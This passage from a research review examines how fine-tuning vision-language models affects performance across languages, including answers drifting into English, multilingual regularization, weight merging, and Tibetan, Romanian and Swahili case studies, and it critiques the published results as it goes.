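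Some text abilities improved, perhaps because pictures show facts that text seldom states. Ratzlaff and colleagues sampled CommonsenseQA questions that only the visually tuned models got right. For 60% of these questions, a picture could have shown the relevant fact, such as where cars usually travel at very high speeds.

All three studies tested text ability in English, the language of nearly all the visual data. A backbone might lose more ability in languages absent from the tuning data, but these benchmarks could not detect that loss.

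### Mixing multilingual text into the training

Pikabea and colleagues tried to keep the model's other languages in use during visual training. Their method, multilingual textual regularization, added 315,496 text-only examples, roughly one for every 20 visual ones. The text covered 21 languages, with English the most common. The method does not require captioned images in every language, so it is attractive where only plain text is available.

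The backbone's visual training had three stages: detailed captions, then tasks with single images, then tasks with several images or video. The researchers compared three schedules for the text: spreading it over all three stages, spreading it over the last two, and adding it only in the last. The table shows the percentage of captions in the prompt's language.

| Language | No added text | Last stage only | Last two stages | All three stages |
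|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.7 | 24.5 | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 38.4 | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| French | 12.2 | 29.9 | 74.9 | 85.7 |
| Dutch | 5.6 | 49.2 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 50.9 | 24.8 | 52.9 |

Adding the text early in training worked best, and adding it only at the end did not undo the tendency to answer in English. The finer differences are less reliable, because the team trained each version only once and the results for different amounts of text were erratic. With a quarter of the text, Russian rose from 52.9% to 91.5%. With twice as much, German fell from 88.7% to 73.3%. Even the smallest amount tested, about one text example for every 80 visual ones, gave at least 69.8% in all five languages.

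The training text has to include each language the model will need. When Pikabea and colleagues left out German but kept the other languages, only 5.4% of the captions requested in German were in German. They ran this test only for German, but the result is so close to the original 2.7% that a team should not count on French or Spanish text to keep its model answering in Swahili.

GlotLID also accepts captions that contain some English, such as a Dutch one that included the words "outdoor seating" and "sailboat". The researchers therefore used a language model to check whether each caption was entirely in one language. When only captions that passed both checks are counted, the figure for the three-stage version drops to about 64% in German and 88% in Spanish. These estimates are low, since the language model also rejected 8% of the human-written German captions.

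The added text did little harm to visual ability. On four English benchmarks, the three-stage version gained about 1.5 points on two and lost 0.7 and 2.7 points on the others. Its captions also overlapped more with human ones in every language tested, but outside English much of that gain must come from writing in the right language.

The method is untested on Swahili or any language outside Europe. It also relies on a backbone that is already proficient in the target languages, as Salamandra was. A small amount of Swahili text can get a model to use the Swahili it has already learned, but it probably cannot teach the language to a backbone with very little Swahili ability.

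### Merging with the original backbone

Model merging is a remedy that takes less compute. It combines the weights of the tuned backbone with those of the original, without further training. Developers also use merging to add low-resource languages, but here it is meant to recover what visual tuning damaged. Merging alone was not enough for Salamandra. An equal mix of the original backbone and the version trained without added text raised German fidelity only from 2.7% to 15.0%, and French from 12.2% to 47.4%.

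Merging worked better on the version trained on multilingual text in all three stages, but the loss in visual performance depended heavily on the merging proportions. In this table, fidelity is the average for the five languages above, and the last three columns are scores on English visual benchmarks.

| Share of original backbone | Language fidelity | AI2D (diagrams) | RealWorldQA (everyday photos) | MMStar (mixed tasks) |
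|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 75.4 | 54.3 | 48.9 |
| 25% | 87.4% | 72.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| 50% | 94.9% | 57.2 | 52.2 | 42.3 |
| 75% | 99.5% | 42.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |

Pikabea and colleagues used the equal mix as their main merged model and concluded that merging damages visual performance. Their 25% mix looks better, with a gain of 5 points in fidelity and little change in the visual average. Ratzlaff and colleagues likewise found that a merging weight of only 0.1 recovered most of the text ability their Mistral model had lost and improved three of its five visual scores.

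Yu and Ananiadou tried to merge more selectively. They found that visual tuning changes a few neurons a lot and most only slightly, and they suspected that the large changes hold the new visual skills while the many small ones cause the damage. Their general merging framework, Locate-then-Merge, selects some of the changes made by tuning and adds them to the original backbone. The framework also covers simpler methods. Their own method, Neuron-Fusion, adds only part of the changes but keeps those in the most altered neurons at or near full strength.

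In Llama 3, the best version of the selective method raised the average text score from 57.1% to 61.9%, close to the original 62.9%, while the visual average fell from 64.8% to 63.9%. A simple merge that scaled all the changes equally did almost as well, with 61.4% on text and the same visual average. The researchers did not measure which language the models answered in, so their results don't show whether the selective method would bring back Swahili answers any better than the simple merge.

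A team that uses LoRA can try simple merging at almost no cost. Mixing a share s of the starting model into the tuned one gives

(1 − s)(W₀ + (α/r)BA) + sW₀ = W₀ + (1 − s)(α/r)BA

This is the same as scaling down the LoRA update, so the marketplace team could test several strengths on its Swahili questions and product photos without retraining.

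## Does training on one language's task data help or harm other languages?

Fine-tuning a finished vision-language model on task data in one language usually does little to improve its performance in other languages and often makes it worse. The results of the few direct tests are consistent on this point, but they don't show how much of the loss is lost ability and how much comes from models answering in the wrong language. Training on data in several languages avoids most of the harm, at least for the languages included.

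### English artwork explanations, tested in ten languages

The most direct test is by Ozaki and colleagues, who tuned LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL on English text about 6,413 artworks. Their main measure, entity coverage, is how well each explanation covers the entities in the matching section of the Wikipedia article. Entities are terms that link to other articles, typically people, places and other works.

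Entity coverage = entities in the Wikipedia text that the explanation mentions ÷ all entities in the Wikipedia text

If a section on the history of the Mona Lisa links to ten terms and the model mentions two of them, coverage is 20%. Coverage does not measure whether the model's statements about those two terms are true.

In the main comparison, the prompts were in English and named the language for the answer. The researchers used a small set of 28 artworks that have articles in all ten languages, and a full set of 738 to 2,707 artworks per language. The table gives percentage coverage before and after training, counting only exact matches.

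| Answer language | LLaVA-NeXT, 28 artworks | LLaVA-NeXT, full set | Qwen-VL, 28 artworks | Qwen-VL, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.5 → 17.0 | 17.7 → 17.9 | 21.1 → 21.1 | 14.6 → 20.1 |
| Spanish | 0.0 → 6.2 | 10.4 → 5.0 | 10.8 → 4.3 | 8.1 → 4.2 |
| French | 1.0 → 8.4 | 9.7 → 7.0 | 12.1 → 7.2 | 7.6 → 6.4 |
| German | 14.0 → 6.8 | 10.3 → 5.5 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 7.8 → 4.8 |
| Italian | 8.5 → 5.9 | 9.6 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 5.5 | 7.1 → 6.1 |
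| Dutch | 12.2 → 9.4 | 7.9 → 7.9 | 11.1 → 12.7 | 7.4 → 6.7 |
| Swedish | 15.0 → 10.0 | 13.1 → 9.4 | 10.4 → 9.0 | 10.6 → 9.5 |
| Russian | 10.3 → 0.6 | 7.9 → 0.4 | 4.6 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 0.2 |
| Japanese | 8.7 → 0.3 | 8.7 → 0.5 | 3.5 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 0.2 |
| Chinese | 14.0 → 0.1 | 10.8 → 0.6 | 10.7 → 0.4 | 8.6 → 0.4 |

The results for the 28 artworks are mixed. LLaVA-NeXT got worse in English but better in Spanish and French. Qwen-VL stayed level in English, lost more than half its coverage in Spanish and improved slightly in Dutch. On the full set, both models lost coverage in all nine languages other than English, except that LLaVA-NeXT barely changed in Dutch. LLaVA-NeXT's gains in Spanish and French on the 28 artworks started from scores of 0.0 and 1.0, which look like a fluke, since the same model started at about 10 in both languages on the full set.

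Ozaki and colleagues conclude that English tuning made performance worse. Results on the full set support this for the other nine languages but not for English, where Qwen-VL gained 5.5 points. Its Spanish coverage fell by 3.9 points, so Spanish lost about 9.4 points relative to English. That figure is rough because the full set uses different artworks in each language.

The models did learn something about connecting facts from the English training, but they hardly used it in other languages. A second measure, entity co-occurrence, checks whether an explanation mentions the same entities together as the Wikipedia text does. On the full set, it rose from about 1.3 to 5.7 in English for both models. In the other languages, it rose or fell by less than one point. The measure adjusts for length, but the English gain was about the same for LLaVA-NeXT, whose answers became shorter, as for Qwen-VL,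 whose answers became longer.

The full set may understate the harm. The researchers found the non-English articles through the English ones, and they used 60% of the English artworks for training. So many artworks in the non-English tests were probably also in the training data, which should have helped the tuned models.

A customer who writes in Swahili expects an answer in Swahili, so the tests in which the prompt and the answer share a language are closer to the marketplace case. These are the results for a middle set of 306 artworks:

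| Language of prompt and answer | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.6 → 13.8 | 19.7 → 19.2 |
| Spanish | 12.8 → 9.5 | 10.4 → 3.1 |
| French | 13.7 → 8.6 | 11.9 → 9.2 |
| Japanese | 20.7 → 14.1 | 17.3 → 3.3 |

With 306 artworks, every score fell, including Qwen-VL's French coverage, which had risen from 19.4% to 24.2% on the smaller set of 28. The smaller set had 856 French prompts, but many were about the same few paintings, so they were far from independent.

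The two models were also trained with different learning rates and different values of α/r, the factor that scales the LoRA update (2 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.25 for Qwen-VL). These differences may partly explain the contrast between the models.

### Shorter answers and answers in the wrong language

Part of LLaVA-NeXT's loss may reflect shorter answers, because a long explanation has room for more names. On the 28 artworks, its English explanations became two thirds shorter while coverage fell by about one third, so the tuned model mentioned roughly twice as many of the right entities relative to the length of its text. On the full set, its explanations shrank just as much, but coverage did not fall.

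Answer length also distorts the comparison between languages. On the 306 artworks, LLaVA-NeXT's English answers shrank from 259 to 86, while its Spanish answers shrank only from 203 to 141. Coverage fell by 8.8 points in English and 3.3 points in Spanish, but much of that 5.5-point difference could come from the longer Spanish answers.

Qwen-VL's answers got longer, so shorter answers don't explain its losses. When it answered Spanish prompts in Spanish, the average length doubled from 149 to 299, while coverage fell by more than two thirds.

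Length also can't explain why coverage fell almost to zero in both models when an English prompt asked for Russian, Japanese or Chinese. The models may have answered in English. "Louvre" is spelled the same in English, French and German, so an English answer can still get some coverage against a French or German text, but it gets almost none against a Japanese text.

LLaVA-NeXT's Japanese results fit this explanation. On the 306 artworks, the tuned model scored 0.3% when an English prompt asked for an answer in Japanese but 14.1% when the prompt was in Japanese, so it could evidently still produce many of the Japanese names. Ozaki and colleagues suggest that the English training made the models lose some of their earlier abilities, but they did not report the language of the answers. Qwen-VL scored low in Japanese with either kind of prompt, so it may have lost more than the tendency to answer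 in the requested language.

### Training on one translation direction

Translation makes it easier to see how far a narrow skill spreads, because the task stays the same while the languages change. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* by fine-tuning four open models to translate the text in images. They used LoRA and OCRMT30K, which contains about 30,000 images with Chinese text and English translations. One passage in the paper gives the translation direction as English to Chinese, but the description of the data set gives it as Chinese to English.

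They tested the models on three sets of images:

- OCRMT30K, the source of the training data.
- MTIT6, which covers six directions between English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.
- MIT-10M, with text in eight languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, and translations of each into 13 others.

The table shows BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

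| Model | OCRMT30K | MTIT6 | MIT-10M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.8 → 25.1 | 25.5 → 15.0 | 17.8 → 16.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 15.1 → 19.4 | 21.2 → 6.3 | 12.1 → 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.4 → 18.2 | 21.5 → 9.4 | 14.0 → 12.4 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 8.5 → 15.5 | 14.7 → 10.1 | 9.1 → 8.5 |

All four models improved on the test set they had trained for and got worse on the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning on one well-resourced language pair harms translation in both high- and low-resource directions. They report averages over each test set, so readers can't check single directions such as Hindi to English. The largest average losses were on MTIT6, even though its four languages all have plenty of text online.

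Some of the loss may again come from output in the wrong language. Every training example had an English answer, so a tuned model might write English even when the prompt asks for Korean. Scores on a second metric, COMET, suggest this. COMET compares meanings more than exact words, and Wang and colleagues note that it can give a score above 0.8 to the English word "EXIT" when a model copies it without translating it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's BLEU score on MTIT6 fell by 41%, but its COMET score fell by only 12%. Many correct translations into the wrong language would produce such a gap, though loose paraphrases could also contribute.

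### Balancing the language pairs

Wang and colleagues then tried training on MIT-10M with the same number of examples for every language pair. Eight source languages with 13 targets each make 104 pairs, so 500 examples per pair come to 52,000 in total. These are the averages of nine scores (three metrics on each of the three test sets):

| Model | Original | Chinese to English only | 500 per pair | 1,000 per pair |
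|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 54.7 | 49.0 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.3 | 51.3 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 49.9 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 52.0 |

Training on balanced data beat training on a single direction for every model. With 500 examples per pair, balanced training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 2.51 points over the original but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 1.2 points, although the researchers write that this strategy improved all the models.

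Its apparent recovery with 1,000 examples is also doubtful. The original model scored 57.8 using a separate text-recognition tool, but the tuned model scored 60.1 without it, according to the labels in a more detailed table. With the tool, both models scored 57.8. Without it, the score rose from 57.0 to 60.1 after tuning. Balanced training may therefore have improved the model's ability to read text in images, which matters less when another program already supplies the text.

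The tool does not explain the damage from training on a single translation direction. Even without the tool, the original models had higher BLEU scores on MTIT6 than the models tuned on Chinese-to-English translation.

The two kinds of training data differ in more than their languages, which further weakens the comparison between them. The balanced set is larger, and GPT-4 wrote its translations, while human translators wrote those in OCRMT30K. The balanced set also comes from the same collection as one of the test sets. With 1,000 examples per language pair, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's BLEU score rose from 17.8 to 26.9 on that test set, but by only 1.0 and 1.5 points on the other two.

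AibTrans, a new test set by Wang and colleagues, provides a more independent check. It contains product images from Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, with human translations from Chinese into seven languages, including Arabic and Hindi. After balanced training on 1,000 examples per language pair, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained between 4.9 and 6.1 points on a combined translation score, depending on how much text the images contained. The 7-billion-parameter version gained only 0.3 to 2.2 points. All seven languages were in the training data, so this test can't show what happens to a language left out of training.

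A much smaller multilingual set can also work. In *Towards Efficient Multimodal and Multilingual Opinion Extraction for STI* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers collected 2,194 samples in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and held back 200 for testing. They tuned VideoLLaMA2.1, an open model for images and video, to pick out the main opinions in technology news. The F1 score, which combines how many of the right opinions the model finds with how many of its answers are right, changed as follows:

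| Language | No training or examples | Four examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.6 | 39.6 | 51.4 |
| Chinese | 27.3 | 32.4 | 54.9 |
| Spanish | 4.8 | 32.3 | 46.1 |
| Russian | 0.5 | 30.0 | 51.9 |

Much of the improvement in the Russian score after training probably came from the model learning what to extract and how to format it, rather than from learning Russian. Four worked examples in the prompt, one in each language, had already raised the score to 30.0 without any training, so the original model must have understood far more Russian than its first score suggested. Hong and colleagues did not train an English-only version, so their results don't show how much of what the model learned about the task would have carried over to Russian from English examples.

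### English or multilingual questions

*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, 2026) compares multilingual visual instruction tuning with an English-only version. The multilingual training collection, Multi-PixMo, has 40% of its examples in English and 15% each in French, German, Italian and Spanish. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues used it to turn three language models into vision-language models with LLaVA's two-stage recipe, training first on captions and then on questions and answers.

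They varied the language of each stage separately, which isolates the effect of the questions' language. The table compares models trained first on English captions and then on either English or multilingual questions. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the five languages.

| Test | LLaMA, 3 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | LLaMA, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 45.5 → 48.1 | 61.1 → 61.1 | 46.9 → 51.5 |
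| MMBench (mixed tasks) | 69.2 → 70.6 | 78.7 → 78.6 | 72.9 → 73.7 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 67.7 → 67.9 | 75.3 → 74.3 | 66.0 → 69.3 |
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | 81.4 → 78.7 | 84.6 → 83.5 | 82.1 → 78.6 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photos) | 31.1 → 44.9 | 17.0 → 17.2 | 37.0 → 42.0 |
| VQAv2 (open questions) | near zero | 31.4 → 52.0 | near zero |

Baiamonte and colleagues describe multilingual training as consistently beneficial outside English, but these figures are less uniform. Multilingual questions helped the LLaMA backbones on most tests, made little difference to Qwen3 on the multiple-choice tests, and lowered all three scores on POPE. Qwen3 probably had less to gain because it is already strongly multilingual.

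The largest gain for Qwen3 was on VQAv2, where the model writes its own answers instead of choosing from options. Trained on multilingual captions and English questions, it answered 58.7% of the English questions correctly but only 9.9% of the German ones. With English captions and multilingual questions, the scores were 63.1% in English and 48.1% in German. The same model scored about 78% in German on MMBench, whichever language the training questions were in, so it clearly understood German. It may have answered the open German questions in English, which the scoring would count as wrong. A team that tests its model only with multiple-choice questions could miss this problem, and customers in a marketplace mostly ask open questions.

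The language of the captions mattered as well. On ScienceQA, all three backbones did best with multilingual captions and English questions. The two LLaMA backbones also did best on POPE with that combination, while Qwen3 did best with English for both. No combination was best on every test, and each had only one score, so gaps of a point or two could be chance.

The two kinds of training data also differ in style. The English-only models were trained on the original annotations, but a newer model rewrote the text for the multilingual set, making the English part 30% to 40% shorter. Corrections to counting questions may also have helped the multilingual models. The published tables for MME, another benchmark in the study, give the English-only Qwen3 model a German score of 1,510 in one place and 327 in another, so its MME results are of little use for this comparison.

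Adding a narrow task in English did the most damage in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Baiamonte and colleagues mixed questions about synthetic charts and tables into its training. When the questions were in English, the model's average POPE score in the other four languages dropped from 81.3 to 66.8. With multilingual training, including multilingual chart questions, it was 80.4. A model that always answered yes would score 66.7 if half of the correct answers were yes, so this model may have stopped telling present objects from absent ones in those languages. It is unclear whether its English performance fell too, because the published English scores are 84.8 in one table and 66.7 in another.

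Languages outside the training data are harder to assess. Baiamonte and colleagues also used two benchmarks, MTVQA and CVQA, that include languages beyond the five in their training data. Replacing English training questions with multilingual ones raised MTVQA accuracy from 11.5% to 14.5% for the smaller LLaMA model and by 0.9 points for each of the other two models. No CVQA score changed by more than 0.3 points. These averages mix trained and untrained languages, so the gain for untrained ones could be smaller. Training on French and German product questions might help the marketplace's Swahili customers a little, but the team has no reason to rely on that from this evidence.

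## What is gained and lost when the training targets a low-resource language?

A team that needs good Swahili answers can also train on Swahili directly. Studies of training on Tibetan and on Romanian found large gains in the target language, although some of the Romanian gain comes from shorter answers. Losses in other languages are harder to establish because researchers seldom test the languages they leave out of training. When they do report results for several languages, the average score can rise while the English score falls.

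### Adapting Qwen3-VL to Tibetan

Tibetan has its own script and almost no public data that pairs images with text. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FTibSuite*, adapted the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to it with LoRA, in three stages:

1. Text: 2.2 million samples, about 70% in Tibetan and 30% in Chinese. This stage changed only the backbone.
2. Captions: 100,000 Tibetan captions, translated from Chinese, and 50,000 Chinese ones. From here on, the projector was trained too.
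3. Instructions: 30,000 examples in Tibetan, 10,000 in Chinese and a further 10,000 in both languages.

The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. The Chinese data was there to stop the model from forgetting Chinese.

To test the result, the researchers translated several benchmarks into Tibetan. A language model checked the translations, and Tibetan experts corrected the poor ones. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

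| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench in Tibetan (mixed tasks) | 43.0 | 67.8 |
| POPE in Tibetan (is an object in the picture?) | 47.5 | 80.6 |
| BinaryVQA in Tibetan (yes-or-no questions) | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| MME in Tibetan, reading text in pictures | 90.0 | 77.5 |
| MMBench in Chinese | 88.5 | 88.2 |

Guessing gives about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the original model showed little ability to answer POPE or BinaryVQA questions in Tibetan. The adapted model can clearly answer many of them. Most of the MMBench gain came before the instruction stage, since the score had already reached 60.9 after training on captions.

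The drop in reading text is uncertain, because that part of MME has only 40 questions and the model got five more wrong. But a separate experiment suggests that learning a language does not teach a model to read it in pictures. On a private test of Tibetan text in images, the original Qwen3-VL transcribed 0.1% of the samples perfectly. Training it on 30,000 transcription examples raised this to 9.1%, and mixing the same examples into the instruction stage of the Tibetan adaptation raised it to 36.2%. A marketplace team that wants its model to read Swahili labels has an easier task, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, but the team should still test reading separately.

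The model's performance in Chinese barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that mixing in Chinese data was both effective and necessary, but they can't show it was necessary because they did not train a version without it. MMBench is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't test whether the model now answers open-ended Chinese questions in Tibetan.

The researchers did not test the model in English. An English test would be more informative than a Chinese one, because they deliberately kept Chinese in the training data but took no similar step for English.

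### Shorter answers in Romanian

Dima and colleagues trained on Romanian alone. Native speakers translated the captions of about 32,000 everyday photos, and the language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote one question and answer per photo from the captions alone. A human annotator then checked the test set and changed 5,124 of its 6,357 items. The annotator did not check the training set, so it probably contains many of the same faults.

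The table compares three models before and after training. BLEU, also used in the translation experiments, measures shared word sequences. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

| Model | BLEU | BERTScore | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 0.9 → 21.1 | 56.4 → 70.3 | 32.1 → 40.9 |
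| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 8.3 → 26.1 | 70.0 → 71.4 | 61.6 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 14.3 → 34.8 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 58.7 → 53.9 |

BLEU rose sharply for all three models, but BERTScore rose by only 1.5 and 2.3 points for LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, and their recall fell. This is probably because the tuned models write much shorter answers, which contain less surplus text but also leave out more of the reference.

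The grammar results support the same conclusion. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B correct the models' answers and counted its edits. For Qwen2-VL, edits per answer fell 86%, from 5.8 to 0.8, but edits as a share of words fell only from 17.4% to 14.1%. Dividing edits per answer by edits per word suggests that the average answer shrank from about 34 words to 6, so most of the improvement per answer comes from shorter answers. Shorter answers may also explain part of the fall in hallucination, which the researchers measured by looking for nouns missing from the reference. The share of Qwen2-VL's answers with at least one such noun fell from 90% to 57%.

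Short answers may suit a marketplace, and the models also improved beyond the trained task. LLaVA-NeXT's BLEU score for Romanian captions rose from 2.6 to 15.4 without any training on captioning. Captioning is close to the trained task, though, since the training questions came from captions of the same photo collection.

All the tests were in Romanian, so this study could not have detected a change in how the model answers English questions. A model trained only on Romanian answers might start answering them in Romanian. This would be the reverse of the effect of visual instruction tuning, which can make models answer questions in other languages in English.

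### The missing Swahili scores in VLURes

*VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes the marketplace team's language. It contains about 1,000 pictures with full articles in each of English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. Its eight tasks include describing the picture and finding the parts of the article that are unrelated to it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, scores each answer from 1 to 100.

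The researchers fine-tuned six open models on VLURes data: two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, two of PALO, Qwen2-VL, and Maya, a multilingual model that covers the same ten languages as PALO. All six are listed with a score of exactly 0 in Swahili after tuning, and nearly all their Swahili scores before tuning are also 0. These zeros stand for results that the researchers left out because the models' Swahili was unintelligible, so they don't show that tuning had no effect. The researchers excluded Qwen2-VL's Urdu for the same reason. The records are not fully consistent, because the untuned Qwen2-VL has Swahili scores of 57% to 62% under one way of prompting.

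The appendix's tables of changes in English accuracy compare prompts, not models before and after tuning. For example, GPT-4o scored 89.8% at naming objects in English when the article was in English and 85.7% when it was in Japanese. The table records this as a change of −4.1, which reflects the language of the input rather than forgetting.

Separate tables do give scores before and after tuning, and here the problem is the numbers themselves. These are the scores for naming objects, without worked examples or explanations in the prompt:

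| Model | English | Japanese | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 38.6 → 48.9 | 41.4 → 51.7 | none |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60.0 → 68.8 | 62.7 → 71.5 | none |
| PALO-7B | 39.5 → 48.3 | 40.5 → 49.3 | 50.7 → 59.5 |
| Maya-8B | 40.8 → 49.6 | 46.6 → 55.4 | 49.8 → 58.6 |

LLaVA-NeXT gained 10.3 points in both languages, and the other three models gained 8.8 points in every language. With this way of prompting, the same two figures recur across all eight tasks. Separate measurements would almost never agree to a tenth of a point. The pattern also appears between two untuned models: Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scores 3.7 points above GPT-4o mini on almost every task and language in the same part of the table. The scores therefore can't be used as evidence of gains or losses from tuning in any language.

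The failure in Swahili does not depend on those scores. If the training data included the Swahili part of VLURes, roughly 1,000 articles with pictures were not enough to teach these models the language. Xu and colleagues used more than a million Tibetan texts before training their model on any Tibetan captions.

### Adding languages without images

Text is much easier to collect than captioned images, but training a finished vision-language model on text alone can disrupt what it learned about images. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VFA*, avoid this by training a different copy of the backbone. Their method, vision-free adaptation, has three steps:

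1. Take the original backbone, as it was before any visual training, and fine-tune it on text in many languages. The researchers used 100,000 examples.
2. Subtract the original weights from the tuned ones. The difference represents what the text training changed.
3. Add this difference, scaled by a factor α, to the backbone inside the vision-language model. The vision encoder and projector stay as they were.

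In symbols:

θ_merged = θ_VLM + α(θ_text − θ_original)

θ_VLM is the backbone's weights after visual training, and θ_text is its weights after text training. As an invented example, suppose a weight starts at 1.00, visual training raises it to 1.20, and text training separately lowers it from 1.00 to 0.90. With α = 1, the merged weight is 1.20 − 0.10 = 1.10.

The researchers also tried other ways of combining the changes and chose one for each model with a separate benchmark. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, they kept half of each change:

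θ_merged = θ_original + 0.5[(θ_VLM − θ_original) + (θ_text − θ_original)]

The weight in the example then becomes 1.05, so this version adds the language training at half strength and undoes half of the visual training. It did little damage to general visual ability, with MMBench going from 79.6 to 80.1. Mixing Salamandra equally with its original backbone did much more harm, perhaps because Salamandra's visual training was longer.

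Li and colleagues estimate that training on text takes about 10 hours of processor time on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, compared with 320 for standard training on images. The difference can be reused in any vision-language model built on the same backbone. But the method requires the original backbone's weights, which some developers may not publish. Other ways to limit the side effects include training on balanced multilingual data and PLAST, which trains only a model's early layers.

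For comparison, the researchers also trained LLaVA-NeXT directly on the multilingual text. This lowered its average over six multilingual benchmarks by 3.4 points, whereas vision-free adaptation raised it by 6.4. Most of the fall came from MaRVL, a test of true-or-false statements about pairs of images, where the score dropped from 46.3% to 6.5%. Qwen2.5-VL's MaRVL score dropped to 0% after the same training. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Without MaRVL, direct training raised LLaVA-NeXT's average by 3.9 points and vision-free adaptation raised it by 5.8.

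### Losses inside an average gain

Of the six benchmarks, xGQA is the closest to the marketplace case, because it asks short questions about everyday photos. Vision-free adaptation raised LLaVA-NeXT-8B's average by 1.8 points. The results by language are less uniform:

| Language | Before | After | Change | Change relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 43.3 | 49.2 | +5.9 | +10.3 |
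| Bengali | 12.2 | 17.2 | +5.0 | +9.4 |
| Portuguese | 47.0 | 50.2 | +3.2 | +7.6 |
| Russian | 45.2 | 48.0 | +2.8 | +7.2 |
| Korean | 43.2 | 44.7 | +1.5 | +5.9 |
| Indonesian | 40.0 | 41.4 | +1.4 | +5.8 |
| Chinese | 49.7 | 48.6 | −1.1 | +3.3 |
| English | 68.2 | 63.8 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Average of the eight | 43.6 | 45.4 | +1.8 | |

The average weights every language equally, but customers don't use them equally. If 80% of a shop's questions came in English and 20% in Bengali, overall accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points (0.8 × −4.4 + 0.2 × 5.0). The change relative to English can also mislead. Chinese gains 3.3 points by that measure because English fell further, even though the Chinese score fell too, so a team needs both columns. The study gives one score per language with no margin of error, so changes of about a point, such as those in Chinese and Indonesian, could be chance.

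English fell on xGQA in all five models in the main comparison, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. However, LLaVA-NeXT's English score rose by 1.9 points on a benchmark of exam questions and by 3.3 on another of university-level problems, so the loss of English was not general. On the university-level problems, Arabic fell by 3.0 points while the average rose by 0.9. Which language loses points seems to depend on the task. Dima and colleagues note in their survey that PALO and Chitrarth, which were trained on images in many languages, gained in low-resource languages but also lost a little in English.

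A large average gain may also reflect a change in answer language more than better understanding. A third of LLaVA-NeXT's improvement over the six benchmarks came from captioning in 36 languages. Before adaptation, it scored 30.4 on captioning in English but close to zero in most other languages, including 0.1 in Dutch and 0.9 in French. Afterwards, it scored 28.0 in Dutch and 25.7 in French. The model had most likely been writing captions in English, and the added text training led it to switch languages.

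### How much Swahili the method adds

Swahili is on the list of languages in the training text for vision-free adaptation, yet the results offer the marketplace team little encouragement. On MaRVL, these were the Swahili scores:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44% | 54% |
| Idefics3-8B | 25% | 58% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 52% | 56% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 51% | 52% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 50% | 50% |

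Idefics3 gained 33 points, but it started far below chance and ended only slightly above it. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 questions per language, so even 58% could be luck. Swahili captions did not clearly improve either. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen2.5-VL's caption score fell from 9.7 to 8.6, and Idefics3's rose from 10.5 to 11.3.

An example from Li and colleagues shows that a score can rise without the answer improving. The photo shows a man playing the piano, with another man behind him holding a drum. Asked for a Swahili caption, the original model wrote in English that a man in a white shirt was playing a piano. The adapted model wrote in Swahili, but its caption means roughly that a man can help with their work, such as choosing a piano. The score rose from 0.23 to 0.48. A Swahili-speaking customer would get a nonsensical answer in the right language,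 so a team needs native speakers to read at least some of the output.

Text training also seems to be a limited substitute for training on multilingual data with images. Pangea, a model trained on 6 million multilingual examples with images, averaged 50.3 on the six benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for Qwen2-VL with vision-free adaptation. Pangea led by more on xGQA's questions about photos, scoring 62.6 to Qwen2-VL's 51.6. The averages were closer because Pangea did worse than Qwen2-VL on the exam questions.

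### Untrained languages and safety

Vision-free adaptation provides the only hint about how training affects languages outside the training data. Li and colleagues list 28 languages for their training text, and the captioning test includes others. LLaVA-NeXT improved in most of these others, such as Dutch, Finnish (0.0 to 9.6) and Maori (0.0 to 8.3), but fell in Quechua (1.9 to 0.3). The training may have weakened the tendency to caption in English even for languages it did not include. That would be more encouraging than the result for Salamandra, which hardly ever captioned in German when the added text contained no German. But the list of 28 may be incomplete or wrong, because it includes Hindi and Romanian, which the researchers elsewhere describe as missing from their main set of languages. They also do not report results for trained and untrained languages separately.

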